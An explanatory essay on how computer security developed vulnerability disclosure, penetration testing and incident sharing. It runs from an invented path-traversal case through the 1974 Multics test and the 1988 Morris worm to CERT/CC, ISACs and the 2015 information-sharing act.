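# How computer security learned to disclose flaws and share incidents, and what AI can take from it

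## How a software flaw is found, reported and fixed

Computer security is the work of protecting computers, and the information on them, from people who have no right to use them. Much of that work concerns mistakes in software, which every large program has. A few of these mistakes let a stranger read private files, take control of a machine or stop it working. Since the 1970s the people who write, run and study software have built institutions to deal with such mistakes, including teams that attack a system with its owner's permission, offices that take in reports of flaws, a public list that numbers each flaw, rewards for people who find flaws, and laws that require companies to warn people whose data has been stolen. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that supervise them, now have to decide how much of this to copy.

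Each of these institutions deals with some stage in the life of a flaw, and an invented example can illustrate the stages. A small company called Marlow sells Paperbarn, a program that clinics, law firms and town councils use to share documents through a web browser. About 5,000 customers run it on their own servers.

| Day | What happens | Who knows of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A Marlow programmer writes the faulty code, which goes out in the next version | Nobody |
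| 900 | Vera, a security consultant, finds it | Vera |
| 903 | Vera writes to Marlow | Vera and Marlow |
| 905 | Marlow confirms that she is right | Vera and Marlow |
| 960 | Marlow releases a repair, and both publish a notice | Anyone who reads the notice |
| 963 | A stranger posts code that uses the flaw | Anyone who looks |
| 975 | An intruder copies a dental clinic's patient records | Anyone who looks |
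| 990 | The clinic installs the repair | Anyone who looks |
| 2,400 | A town council repairs the last server | Anyone who looks |

### The flaw and its finder

Paperbarn keeps shared documents in one folder. When a browser requests "minutes.pdf", the program joins the folder's name to the requested name and sends back whatever file is there. In a file name, two dots and a slash mean "go up one folder", so a request for "../patients.db" returns a database stored beside the shared folder. The programmer forgot to check for such requests. Ordinary requests work, and Marlow's tests don't reveal the flaw.

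The missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness in a system that someone can use to make it do what its owner forbids. The owner doesn't need to have put the rule in writing; a dental clinic forbids strangers to read its patients' records even if it has no written rule about it. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) refers to violating an "explicit or implicit security policy". The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and software makers deal with each other.

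On day 900 Vera is testing a law firm's server at the firm's invitation. She types a file name with two dots in it and receives a file she should not be able to see. Her request is an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Some exploits run to thousands of lines, but this one is short enough to type into a browser's address bar.

She has found a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch (repair) and that the vendor (the software's maker) usually does not know about. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists several competing meanings of the term. Under one, neither the vendor nor the public knows of the flaw. Under another, the flaw has become public before a fix exists, whether or not the vendor knew. Two people can therefore agree that a case is a zero-day but unknowingly mean different things. Under the first, strict meaning,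 the Paperbarn flaw stops being a zero-day on day 903, when Marlow reads Vera's message, although this makes Paperbarn's customers no safer.

### What the finder can do

Vera could do nothing. CERT/CC accepts that this is often reasonable, because the finder may be busy, the code may be somebody else's, or the vendor may have stopped supporting the product. Other finders stay silent because they hope no attacker will find the same flaw. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out that undisclosed flaws and their consequences stay out of public view, so it is hard to check how often that hope comes true. Others fear legal action. In *Encouraging vulnerability treatment*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, says one obstacle to good practice is laws that do too little to protect well-meaning hackers from legal proceedings.

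She could tell the vendor, who is usually best placed to fix the flaw at its source. This works if Marlow has someone to read the message and does not take her for a criminal. Many companies have never received such a report and have no procedure for one. If she and Marlow settle the matter between themselves, which *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) calls direct disclosure, the customers may never learn how long they were in danger.

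She could go to a coordinator, an organisation such as CERT/CC that passes reports on and keeps the parties talking. A coordinator is most useful when the vendor does not answer, when finder and vendor disagree about how serious the flaw is, or when many vendors have the same problem. If the faulty code came from a component that forty other companies also build into their products, Vera would have no practical way of finding them all.

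Full disclosure means publishing everything at once, whether or not a patch exists. Its defenders argue that customers have a right to know what they are running and can then press the vendor to act, and that other researchers can check the claim. But attackers get the details at the same time. A finder can reduce this risk by describing the danger but withholding the technical details, which CERT/CC calls limited disclosure. Users learn enough to protect themselves, and exploits take more work to write.

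Or she could sell what she knows to Marlow, if it pays rewards, or to a business that trades in unrepaired flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) counts subscription services among these businesses.

Vera chooses coordinated disclosure, now the usual practice. She tells the vendor privately first and will publish after a patch or an agreed deadline, though finders and vendors still quarrel over how long that deadline should be. (Some writers keep the term for cases in which an intermediary takes part.)

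### The embargo

From day 903 the flaw is under embargo, which means that those who know about it agree to keep it secret for a time. Marlow confirms the report, tells Vera when to expect a fix, and lets her test the fix before release. They exchange drafts of their public notices. One of them obtains a CVE identifier, a public number that identifies the flaw in every tool and notice. If other companies build Paperbarn into their own products, Marlow may send them the patch a little early.

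Fifty-seven days pass between Vera's message and the patch. Marlow has to reproduce the fault, find its cause, write a repair, test it and get it to customers. CTA, the trade association of American consumer-electronics makers, cites these steps to argue that manufacturers need time, and adds that a hurried emergency fix may serve customers worse than a later and better one. The argument is fair for complicated products, but a slow vendor would make it too, and Vera cannot tell from outside whether Marlow needs the time or is just slow.

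CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes the embargo as an informal agreement that any participant may leave at any time. The penalty for leaving is that others might not invite that participant into the next case. CERT/CC wants every embargo to end on a definite date, a few days to a few months away, and rules out repeated extensions that would delay publication indefinitely. It also wants as few participants as the repair allows.

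If each of *n* parties leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the secret holds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* calculates this for a leak probability of 1 in 1,000 per party. The secret holds 99% of the time with 10 parties, about 90% with 100, and about 37% with 1,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the true one. But a flaw in a component that a thousand companies use will always be harder to keep secret than a flaw in Paperbarn, and flaws in such widely used components would do the most damage if released early. Shortening the embargo makes a leak less likely in either case.

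### Why the patch gives the flaw away

A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It protects only the machines that have it installed. Marlow's patch is three lines long. Before opening a file, the new version works out the file's full location and rejects the request if that location is outside the shared folder.

Marlow cannot give those three lines only to honest customers, because it cannot tell which of its 5,000 customers, or which visitors with a trial copy, mean harm. Shipping Paperbarn as machine code, which is hard for people to read, gives little protection, because common tools can compare an old and a new version and list the differences. On day 960 a stranger does this, finds the new check, and works out what sort of request the old version would accept and the new one would reject, which gives them the exploit. A small patch makes this easier because there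 are fewer differences to examine.

CERT/CC warns that a determined person can find a flaw just from knowing which component has it.

Marlow could slow the stranger down by hiding the three lines among hundreds of other changes, or by releasing them without any notice. But without a notice, customers have no reason to hurry to install the patch, and an attacker who routinely compares every new version can still find the flaw. Releasing the patch therefore protects the customers who install it but increases the danger for everyone else.

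### From the patch to the last machine

Remediation lag is the time between the release of a patch and its installation on affected machines. It is 30 days for the clinic and 1,440 days, close to four years, for the town council. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from an instance, which is one copy running on one system. Marlow repaired the product on day 960, but about 5,000 instances, each controlled by someone else, still had to be repaired. If Marlow had run Paperbarn on its own servers and let customers log in, it could have repaired the service for nearly everyone at once. At the other extreme, the owners of some devices must replace the hardware to fix a flaw.

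Organisations may delay installing a patch for reasons other than carelessness. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) list several in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the American standards agency NIST. An organisation may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown, test the patch first, or update other programs that depend on the patched one. Makers of safety-critical equipment may forbid customers to change anything until a long certification is complete. Testing makes it less likely that a patch will break something, but it gives attackers more time. Managers also tend to see an outage from patching as self-inflicted and an outage from an attack as somebody else's doing. Souppaya and Scarfone call that view misleading, since an organisation can choose when to have an outage for patching but not when an attack will cause one. Delay can also make the next patch more work to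 install, because a patch may require all the earlier ones, and an organisation that has skipped five must then install six in an emergency.

Some machines are never fixed, because the vendor has closed down or dropped the product, or because the owner has decided to leave the machine as it is. According to CERT/CC, security practitioners call such a case a "forever day".

Dates like those in the table can be used to judge whether the process works. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) adopts an older scheme for turning them into measures. Vendor response time runs from notification to acknowledgement, which took two days for Marlow. Time to patch runs from notification to repair, 57 days, and total time to patch runs from discovery to repair, 60 days. Outsiders can rarely calculate these times for a real flaw. Public records nearly always give the date of disclosure,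 but vendors seldom publish the day they received a report, nothing records when the faulty line was written, and organisations keep their installation dates private. A customer therefore cannot tell a vendor that worked steadily for 57 days from one that ignored a report for a year and then wrote the patch in a week.

### Who gains from secrecy and who from publication

| Party | While the flaw is secret | Once it is public |
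|---|---|---|
| Finder | No credit, and a risk that someone else publishes first | Reputation, and perhaps an angry vendor |
| Vendor | Time to repair and no bad press | Embarrassment, but customers who hurry to install the patch |
| Coordinator | The confidence of both sides while work goes on | Its warning reaches users; if it publishes too early, vendors stop confiding in it |
| User | Fewer attackers know, but no chance to protect itself | A chance to act, and a race against attackers |
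| Attacker | Every target stays open, if the attacker already knows | A free exploit, against a shrinking number of targets |

Whether secrecy helps the user depends mostly on whether anyone else has found the flaw, which Vera and Marlow do not know. Eight weeks of secrecy does the clinic little harm if nobody else has found it, but an intruder who has found it gets open access for all that time. Because others can find the same flaw, CERT/CC treats evidence of real attacks as a strong reason to publish sooner.

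Publishing a flaw helps only users who can act on the information. A patch is the best protection, but Souppaya and Scarfone also mention switching off the affected feature or putting the machine behind a firewall. If Vera had published on day 900, the clinic could have disconnected its server from the internet and gone back to sending documents by post for two months, but a hospital that needed Paperbarn to run its wards could not have done so.

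### A flaw, an incident and a data breach

A flaw is a condition of the software and does no harm by itself. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, notes that harm also requires someone able to exploit the flaw and a way to reach it. The town council ran a vulnerable server for 2,400 days, and by luck no attacker ever tried to exploit it.

An incident is an event in which harm, or unauthorised access or action, occurs. On day 970 a prankster uses the flaw to make a warehouse's server read a special system file that has no end. The server hangs and the day's orders go out late. A law firm that has installed the patch receives the same request, and its server rejects it. This is a near miss, an event that stopped short of harm. Definitions of an incident also vary, and two organisations' totals may differ for that reason alone. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* counts attempted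 violations as incidents, so CERT/CC would count both of these events, while a stricter definition would include only the first.

A data breach is an incident in which private information reaches someone with no right to it. The clinic had one on day 975, but the warehouse did not, because nobody learned anything from its server. A breach can also happen without a software flaw, as when a clerk sends the patient list to the wrong address. Patching would not have prevented that breach, but a law that requires warning victims would still apply.

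The clinic's patients do not appear in the table of parties because none of them chose, ran or tested Paperbarn. The intruder took their names and medical histories. Throughout the system, the party who knows of a danger is often not the one who suffers from it. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the bargain an externality. The OECD's *Smart policies for smart products* names externalities and unequal information among the reasons market incentives alone are unlikely to make products secure. Marlow pays the programmers who write a patch and suffers the embarrassment of announcing it, but most of the loss from a late patch falls on others. On day 975, Marlow had known of the flaw for 72 days, and the clinic could have known for 15. The patients had heard nothing, and they would learn of the theft only if the clinic discovered it and then decided, or had a legal duty, to tell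 them.

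## The 1974 Multics break-in test and the growth of a security profession

Vera could test the law firm's server because the firm had invited her. The American military was one of the first organisations to invite such attacks. In the 1960s it began to buy time-sharing computers, which serve many people at once, at separate terminals, by switching quickly between their jobs. Until then, an installation could protect secret files by locking up the whole machine and clearing it between jobs. On a shared machine, a user without a security clearance and an officer working on top-secret files might have programs in memory at the same time. Only the operating system, the program that runs the machine and divides it among users, kept them apart.

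### Why the Air Force attacked its own machines

The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) was the first attempt to set out principles for this problem. Most people call it the Ware report, after Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, who chaired the task force. It distinguishes closed systems, where every user has a clearance and guards protect every terminal and line, from open systems, which also admit uncleared users over unprotected lines. The task force thought that existing technology could make a closed system acceptably secure but not an open one, partly because nobody could verify that a large program was free of errors. It wanted outside experts to carry out some of the tests and, for sensitive systems, some penetration attempts to be unannounced. The report was marked Confidential, although the task force said that a well-stocked technical library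 held everything in it. Rand reissued the report for public release in 1979.

The Air Force wanted open systems largely to save money, since it would otherwise have to buy a separate computer for each level of secrecy or clear every user to the highest level. Anderson (1972) estimated in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that better security might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent. His panel worried most about the "malicious user", who has a legitimate account and writes a program to seize control of the operating system. Manufacturers had designed their controls to contain accidents because they considered a deliberate attack by a customer unrealistic.

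By 1972 several "tiger teams", groups of experts who attack a system to test its protection, had tested both standard commercial systems and specially strengthened ones. Every team known to the panel had broken in. Anderson nevertheless called their value "questionable", because the results depended on who was in the team, and repairing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that no others remained. If a team failed to break in, the owner still would not know whether the system was secure. The panel had a related complaint about the Ware report, whose criteria it considered necessary but not sufficient.

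### What the Multics testers were allowed to do

Major Roger Schell, who managed Anderson's study for the Air Force, also took part in the best-documented of these attacks. Karger and Schell (1974) described it in *Multics Security Evaluation*, which covers work done between March 1972 and June 1973. They attacked Multics, a time-sharing system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and sold by Honeywell. Its designers had made security a goal from the start, and the Pentagon's data centre hoped to use it for work ranging from unclassified to top secret. Karger and Schell (2002) explain in *Thirty Years Later*, a commentary published with a reprint of the report, that Honeywell had rejected an Air Force proposal to strengthen Multics because it thought the system was secure enough. The Air Force wanted the attack to provide evidence that Multics needed strengthening.

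The two men worked under rules that a modern tester would recognise. They were to act as a spy would, reading or changing sensitive data without the staff noticing, but do no real harm. They bought computer time at MIT under a contract that named security testing as its purpose, so the work was legal. They kept their attack programs encrypted and their notes in a safe approved for top-secret papers, and they delayed publication until Honeywell had repaired every hole they described. They practised each attack on a second Multics machine, at an Air Force centre in Rome, New York, before trying it at MIT. Even so, they crashed the MIT system twice through typing mistakes. They caused another crash by working from an out-of-date program listing, and the maintenance staff blamed a disk error.

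### The flaws they found

Karger and Schell had less than half of one person's time for the work. They aimed to find one weakness in each of hardware, software and operating procedures, and found more.

| Area | Flaw or attack | Hours of work | Computer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An instruction that skipped the access check | 73 | $280 |
| Software | A checking routine that a moving address could fool | 30 | $330 |
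| Software | A privileged routine placed within users' reach | 2.5 | $20 |
| Software | A register that users could change but privileged code trusted | 88.5 | $550 |
| Procedures | Forging a user's identity | 15 | $120 |
| Procedures | Copying the password file | 30 | $180 |
| Procedures | Planting a hidden entry point | 18 | $80 |
| Total | | 257 | $1,560 |

The testers found a hardware flaw with a program that tried one forbidden operation a minute for 1,100 hours. No component failed in that time, but one unusual sequence of instructions let a program read or write data without permission. Honeywell told the testers informally that engineers had introduced the flaw while modifying the MIT machine and had then copied the modification to every other site.

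The moving address shows how a sound design can fail in its details. Multics ranked programs in rings, and ring 0 had the most power. A user's program could call a ring 0 program to store a result at a given address, and a checking routine first followed the address to confirm that the user was allowed to write there. Karger and Schell supplied an address that changed each time the machine followed it. The checking routine followed it to a harmless place and approved the request. The ring 0 program then followed it to a place where only ring 0 could write, and wrote there. MIT responded by rejecting every address of that kind, which stopped this attack but did not solve the general problem of checking such requests.

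The privileged routine, which reported errors to users, originally ran in ring 0. The designers moved it out to make it faster, and thought this was safe because a program could enter it at only one point. But when it received an invalid request, it jumped to an address taken from a register that the user could set. Neither the move nor the jump was dangerous alone, which is probably why nobody noticed that they were dangerous together.

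Once the testers could write anywhere in memory, they could get around the procedural controls. They changed the user name that ring 0 had recorded for them, which let them act as any user, including the system administrator. They also reset the dates on files they had altered, so staff who regularly looked for recently changed files saw nothing wrong. The password file, the usual target of a break-in, was of little use to them because they could already read everything else.

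The cost figures are estimates because nobody kept accounts, and the two attackers believed the true costs were lower. The figures also leave out the cost of writing the hardware-testing program. Both attackers had worked on Multics at MIT, although they had left before anyone proposed the test and used no privileged accounts there. Any MIT user could also read the source code, and a foreign intelligence service could have spent hundreds of times as much on an attack.

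### The trap door and the limits of testing

Karger and Schell also wanted to know whether an attacker could create a hole that would remain after the existing ones were repaired. They altered a routine in ring 0 so that it checked 72 bits next to one of its normal inputs every time it ran. If the bits matched a secret key, the routine copied any word of memory the caller chose to any other location. Otherwise it behaved as before. This was a trap door, a hidden entry point that bypasses the normal controls.

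The key has 2⁷² possible values, or about 4.7 × 10²¹. A tester who knew which routine to suspect and tried a billion keys a second would need about 150,000 years to try them all, and an ordinary tester would not know there was a key to look for.

Honeywell removed this trap door before it could reach other sites. The attackers then put a harmless version of another, one instruction short of being dangerous, into the software for Honeywell's next machine, and confirmed that Honeywell had delivered it to the Pentagon. Their published report hinted at it, but nobody found it for about a year, until a security audit at General Motors caught it only because it returned an odd error. The attackers also described a trap door in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. It would put itself back every time someone recompiled the system, so reading the source code is not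 a complete defence either. Ken Thompson later built one for an early version of Unix.

Karger and Schell concluded that finding and repairing flaws cannot show a system to be secure, as Anderson's panel had concluded about tiger teams. In 2002 they called quality testing and authorised hacking "utterly useless" against malicious code with a secret trigger, though they accepted that such tests find other kinds of flaw worth repairing. They wanted a small core, or security kernel, that would check every access to data, that no user could tamper with, and that would be short enough for someone to prove correct. The Air Force began to fund such a kernel for Multics, but in August 1976 it ordered an end to all its computer security work. Honeywell's strengthened Multics earned a good government rating in 1985, but nobody rebuilt it around the kernel.

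Even known holes could take a long time to close. On 14 September 1973 the testers made an illegal message appear on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. The message quoted a Honeywell press release that falsely claimed the Air Force had certified Multics as secure. Honeywell did not identify the cause until March 1974. Meanwhile, MIT kept a list of verified flaws that it had not yet repaired. *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974) went to 19 named people, including Schell, much like a modern embargo.

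### How the skill spread

Provably secure kernels were slow and expensive to build, while an attack needed only a few capable people and some computer time. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues recommended penetration testing as a cost-effective measure until designs such as the security kernel became available, and stressed how much the testers learned. EDP Analyzer's *The Security of Managers' Information* (1979) told business readers that nearly every carefully planned penetration test had succeeded.

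Hobbyists were learning the same skills without permission. In the 1980s they traded techniques on dial-up bulletin boards and in electronic magazines such as *Phrack*, and some broke into other people's machines to practise. In 1993 Jeff Moss held the first DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas that also attracted security staff and government agents. Four years later he started Black Hat, a more expensive conference for companies.

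Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema brought the attacker's method to ordinary system administrators. In *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It* (1993), they advised administrators to examine their own machines as an intruder would, checking which services strangers could reach, which files the machines shared too widely and which other machines they trusted. In 1995 they released SATAN, a free program that ran many of these checks automatically. Critics objected that it would help intruders just as much, and most attack tools since have drawn the same objection.

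In May 1998 seven members of L0pht, a hacker group from the Boston area, testified to a Senate committee under their hacker names. They said any one of them could make the internet unusable across the country within 30 minutes. They did not demonstrate this, but by hearing their testimony the Senate had treated hackers as people worth consulting. In 2000 L0pht became part of a security consultancy, @stake. IBM and the large accounting firms were already selling penetration tests, and the payment-card industry later made regular tests compulsory for many businesses that handle card data.

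### What certificates test

Buyers of these services needed a way to judge the people who offered them. The best-known certificate, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), dates from 1994. Candidates sit an exam on subjects including risk management, networks, access control and software development. They also need five years of relevant paid work (a degree can replace one year), an endorsement from an existing member and a promise to follow a code of ethics.

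Critics say the CISSP exam rewards broad knowledge and never requires candidates to break into or defend a real machine. A CISSP holder may manage a security programme well but test systems poorly, which matters if a buyer takes the certificate as proof of skill in attack. The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) exam partly addresses this criticism by giving candidates about a day to break into practice machines and another day to write a report. But OSCP candidates know the machines have flaws, because the examiners put them there. A tester working on a client's system has to decide when to stop looking for flaws, and no exam of this kind measures that skill well.

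### Penetration tests and red teams

A penetration test usually has a fixed scope. Marlow might hire a firm for ten days to examine the newest version of Paperbarn, but place Marlow's office network and staff off limits. It would expect a list of flaws ranked by seriousness. The programmers would know about the test and might answer the testers' questions.

A red-team exercise, named after military exercises in which a red side plays the enemy, starts with an objective. The dental clinic might ask a red team to obtain one marked patient record within two months. Of the clinic's staff, only the director would know about the exercise. The team could attack Paperbarn, trick a receptionist into giving up a password, or walk in and use an unlocked computer. It would stop looking for flaws once it had a route that worked, so its report would describe one attack in detail and leave out many flaws.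 But the clinic would learn whether its staff noticed the attack and how they responded.

The Multics test had features of both. The attackers tried to avoid detection, as a red team does, but they left out physical security and aimed for one example from each area.

### The law and the uninvited researcher

Karger and Schell had a contract, but many researchers have no agreement with the owner of the system they test. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Companies can also sue under it, usually if they can show a loss of at least $5,000. Vera's request for "../patients.db" was lawful on the law firm's server because she had permission to test it. If she had sent the same request to the clinic's server, she could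 have broken the law, even if she only wanted to check whether the clinic was in danger too. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court narrowed the act by ruling that a person does not exceed authorised access merely by misusing information he is entitled to obtain. The Court did not settle whether a written policy is enough to put information off limits or whether a technical barrier is required.

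Researchers also face risks from laws other than the hacking law. In July 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), was due to show at the Black Hat conference how an attacker could run code on Cisco routers, which directed much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already released a patch for the flaw he used, but many engineers believed such an attack was impossible. Cisco and ISS decided to cancel the talk, and workers cut his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned from ISS and spoke anyway. The two companies sued him the same day, and he settled the next day by agreeing not to present the material again. The suit relied on copyright and trade secrets because he had studied routers in a laboratory and had not broken into anyone's network.

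In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet. Researchers gained some confidence that an honest test would not lead to federal prosecution, but the act itself did not change, and a later administration could withdraw the policy. The policy would not have helped Lynn, because it does not bind state prosecutors, foreign governments or companies that want to sue.

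Companies can close part of that gap with a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or penalise researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so if a test of Paperbarn also touches a customer's server or a cloud provider's network, Marlow's promise does not stop the customer or the provider from suing. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes one response, in which companies also promise to support a researcher whom a third party pursues over authorised work. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for flaw reports, wrote that version for AI systems because its chief legal officer doubts that the 2022 policy covers all research on them.

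## The Morris worm of 1988 and the first incident response centre

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, was the first person a jury convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. On the evening of 2 November 1988 he released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. It spread across the internet, which then connected roughly 60,000 computers, many of them at universities, laboratories and military sites. By the next morning many of the computers were too busy to use, and nobody had the job of telling their administrators what to do.

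### How the worm got in

Eugene Spafford of Purdue University took the worm's code apart and published *The Internet Worm Program: An Analysis* (1988) within weeks. One way the worm got into computers was through sendmail, the program that delivered much of the internet's mail. Sendmail had a debugging option that let a stranger send commands in place of an address, and many sites had left it on.

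On VAX computers, the worm also attacked finger, a service that told outsiders who was logged in. Finger set aside 512 characters of memory for each request but never checked the request's length. In an attack called a buffer overflow, the worm sent 536 characters, and the extra ones overwrote the address of the instruction that finger would run next, so finger ran the worm's code instead.

The worm also guessed passwords. It tried each user's name, the name backwards and a list of 432 common words. When a password worked, the worm used it to enter the same person's accounts on other computers. Spafford found nothing in the worm that deleted or altered users' files.

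### Why machines overloaded

One copy of the worm would hardly have slowed a machine down. Morris wrote it to check whether a machine already had a copy, and normally one of the two would then stop. But an administrator could have kept the worm out by running a program that always answered yes. To get around this, Morris made one copy in seven ignore the answer and keep running for good. A machine that the worm entered 70 times would end up with about ten permanent copies, and attacks on each machine became more frequent as the worm spread.

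Donn Seeley of the University of Utah recorded the worm's effect on one of the university's VAX computers in *A Tour of the Worm* (1989). The computer's load average, roughly the number of programs waiting to run, was usually about 1 at that time of night.

| Minutes after infection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The worm entered |
| 20 | It began attacking other machines |
| 32 | The load average reached 5 |
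| 72 | The load average reached 16 |
| 77 | The machine could start no more programs |
| 91 | An administrator killed every copy |
| 112 | New copies had pushed the load average to 27 |
| 120 | The administrator shut the machine down |
| 152 | After a restart, the load average reached 37 |

### A defence by mailing list

At about 2.30 on Thursday morning, Eastern time, Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center warned a mailing list that the network was under attack. An hour later Andrew Sudduth, a friend of Morris at Harvard, anonymously posted instructions for stopping the worm. Most readers got his message more than a day late because operators had shut down a mail relay on its route to keep the worm out. By about 5 a.m. programmers at Berkeley had a preliminary fix for sendmail, and by 9 p.m. they had posted patches for all the flaws the worm used.

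Many administrators never saw these messages because they had disconnected their machines. Disconnecting was a sensible defence for each site, but it also kept the site from getting the repair. People who had worked together by email for years often did not have each other's telephone numbers.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the episode in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). It traced the famous figure of 6,000 infected computers to a guess that the worm had reached 10 percent of the machines at MIT. Somebody then applied that percentage to all 60,000 computers on the internet, although the proportion of vulnerable machines varied between sites. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. GAO's main criticism was that the internet had no focal point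 for dealing with internet-wide security problems.

### What an incident response team does

By the end of 1988, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded the network that grew into the internet, had set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) in Pittsburgh. The team had a small staff, a 24-hour telephone line and a list of outside experts to call. It later became CERT/CC, one of the coordinators Vera could have contacted about Paperbarn.

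Suppose the dental clinic's director sees strange requests in her server's log on day 988 and phones such a team. The person on duty gives the case a number, confirms who she is and asks whether the intruder is still active, because attacks in progress take priority. He tells her to disconnect the server but not to wipe it, since that would destroy the evidence. An analyst recognises the two dots in the requests, finds Marlow's notice from day 960, and tells her to install the patch before reconnecting. With her permission, the team sends the intruder's network address to other teams and to the intruder's internet provider, without naming the clinic. If the patch did not stop the requests, the analyst would have found a new flaw and would report it to Marlow under embargo. The team cannot order the clinic, the provider or Marlow to do anything.

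Since 2020, CERT/CC has run a website for reporting flaws, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), where a finder, the coordinators and every affected vendor can discuss a case together. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber agency in the United States, also directs finders to VINCE, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

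CERT/CC counted 6 incidents in 1988, 132 in 1989 and 137,529 in 2003. It then stopped publishing the count, because automated attacks had become so common that the number meant little.

DARPA had intended the Pittsburgh team as a prototype for others. One team could not know every network's equipment, speak every victim's language or have standing with every government. The Energy Department formed its own team in 1989. That October another worm spread through a network that NASA and the Energy Department used, and the teams had trouble coordinating across time zones and languages. In 1990 eleven teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of members. FIRST gives its members a way to reach one another but does not direct them, and existing members vouch for new ones.

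### Sector centres and the traffic light protocol

In Presidential Decision Directive 63 of May 1998, President Clinton asked the private companies that run banks, power grids and telephone networks to share information about attacks. The plan was for one national centre, but companies preferred to share with others in their own trade, who face the same attackers and run similar equipment. Banks opened their information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) in 1999, and other sectors followed. If a criminal sends a false invoice to one bank, the bank can give the ISAC the sender's address, and the ISAC can pass it to the other banks without naming the victim.

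Members will not share much unless they can control where the information goes next. Most use the traffic light protocol for this, which a British government agency devised in the early 2000s and FIRST now maintains.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the conversation |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same, and clients who need it |
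| Green | The wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own. As with an embargo, a member who ignores them mainly risks receiving less information in future.

### Why members hold back

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) built an economic model of such arrangements in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. A simplified version has two banks, each of which needs $100,000 worth of protection. If one bank shares what it learns from its security spending, the other gets protection worth a quarter of that spending. If *x* is what each bank spends when both share, then *x* + 0.25*x* = $100,000, so *x* = $80,000. Both banks are as safe as before, and each saves $20,000.

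But suppose bank A takes bank B's information and sends nothing back. B must then spend the full $100,000, while A gets $25,000 worth of protection from that information and so spends only $75,000. A does better by holding back. B can work this out too, and if both hold back, each spends $100,000 again.

In the full model, sharing always leads firms to spend less on security, but their security can rise or fall. Gordon and his colleagues concluded that without some added incentive to share, members will free-ride, taking information without contributing any. The simplified version leaves out some defences that real ISACs have, as the same members deal with each other for years and an ISAC can expel one that never contributes. It also ignores the drawbacks of sharing, such as lawyers' time, embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit.

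### The 2015 act and its lapses

Congress tried to reduce the legal risk of sharing threat information with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains, companies that share this information under the act are protected from liability, including under antitrust law, and the information is exempt from public-records laws. In return, they must remove personal details. Sharing remains voluntary, although a separate 2022 law will require some companies to report attacks.

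The government carries out the act partly through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that sends signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address, straight from one organisation's computers to another's. In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, published an audit of the service. The number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, and the number of participants was the lowest since 2017. One important cause was that a federal agency stopped supplying indicators because of security concerns, after having supplied many of them. CISA also had no plan for recruiting or keeping suppliers. The legal protections were fully in force throughout. The audit fits the economic model, in which removing an obstacle to sharing does not give anyone a reason to share.

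The act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, let it lapse again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, and then extended it to 30 September. A stopgap funding law extended it further, to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Lawyers disagree about whether the act's protections cover the gaps. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the February renewal as retroactive to the first expiry, but Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that CISA's guidance treats both gaps as periods without protection.

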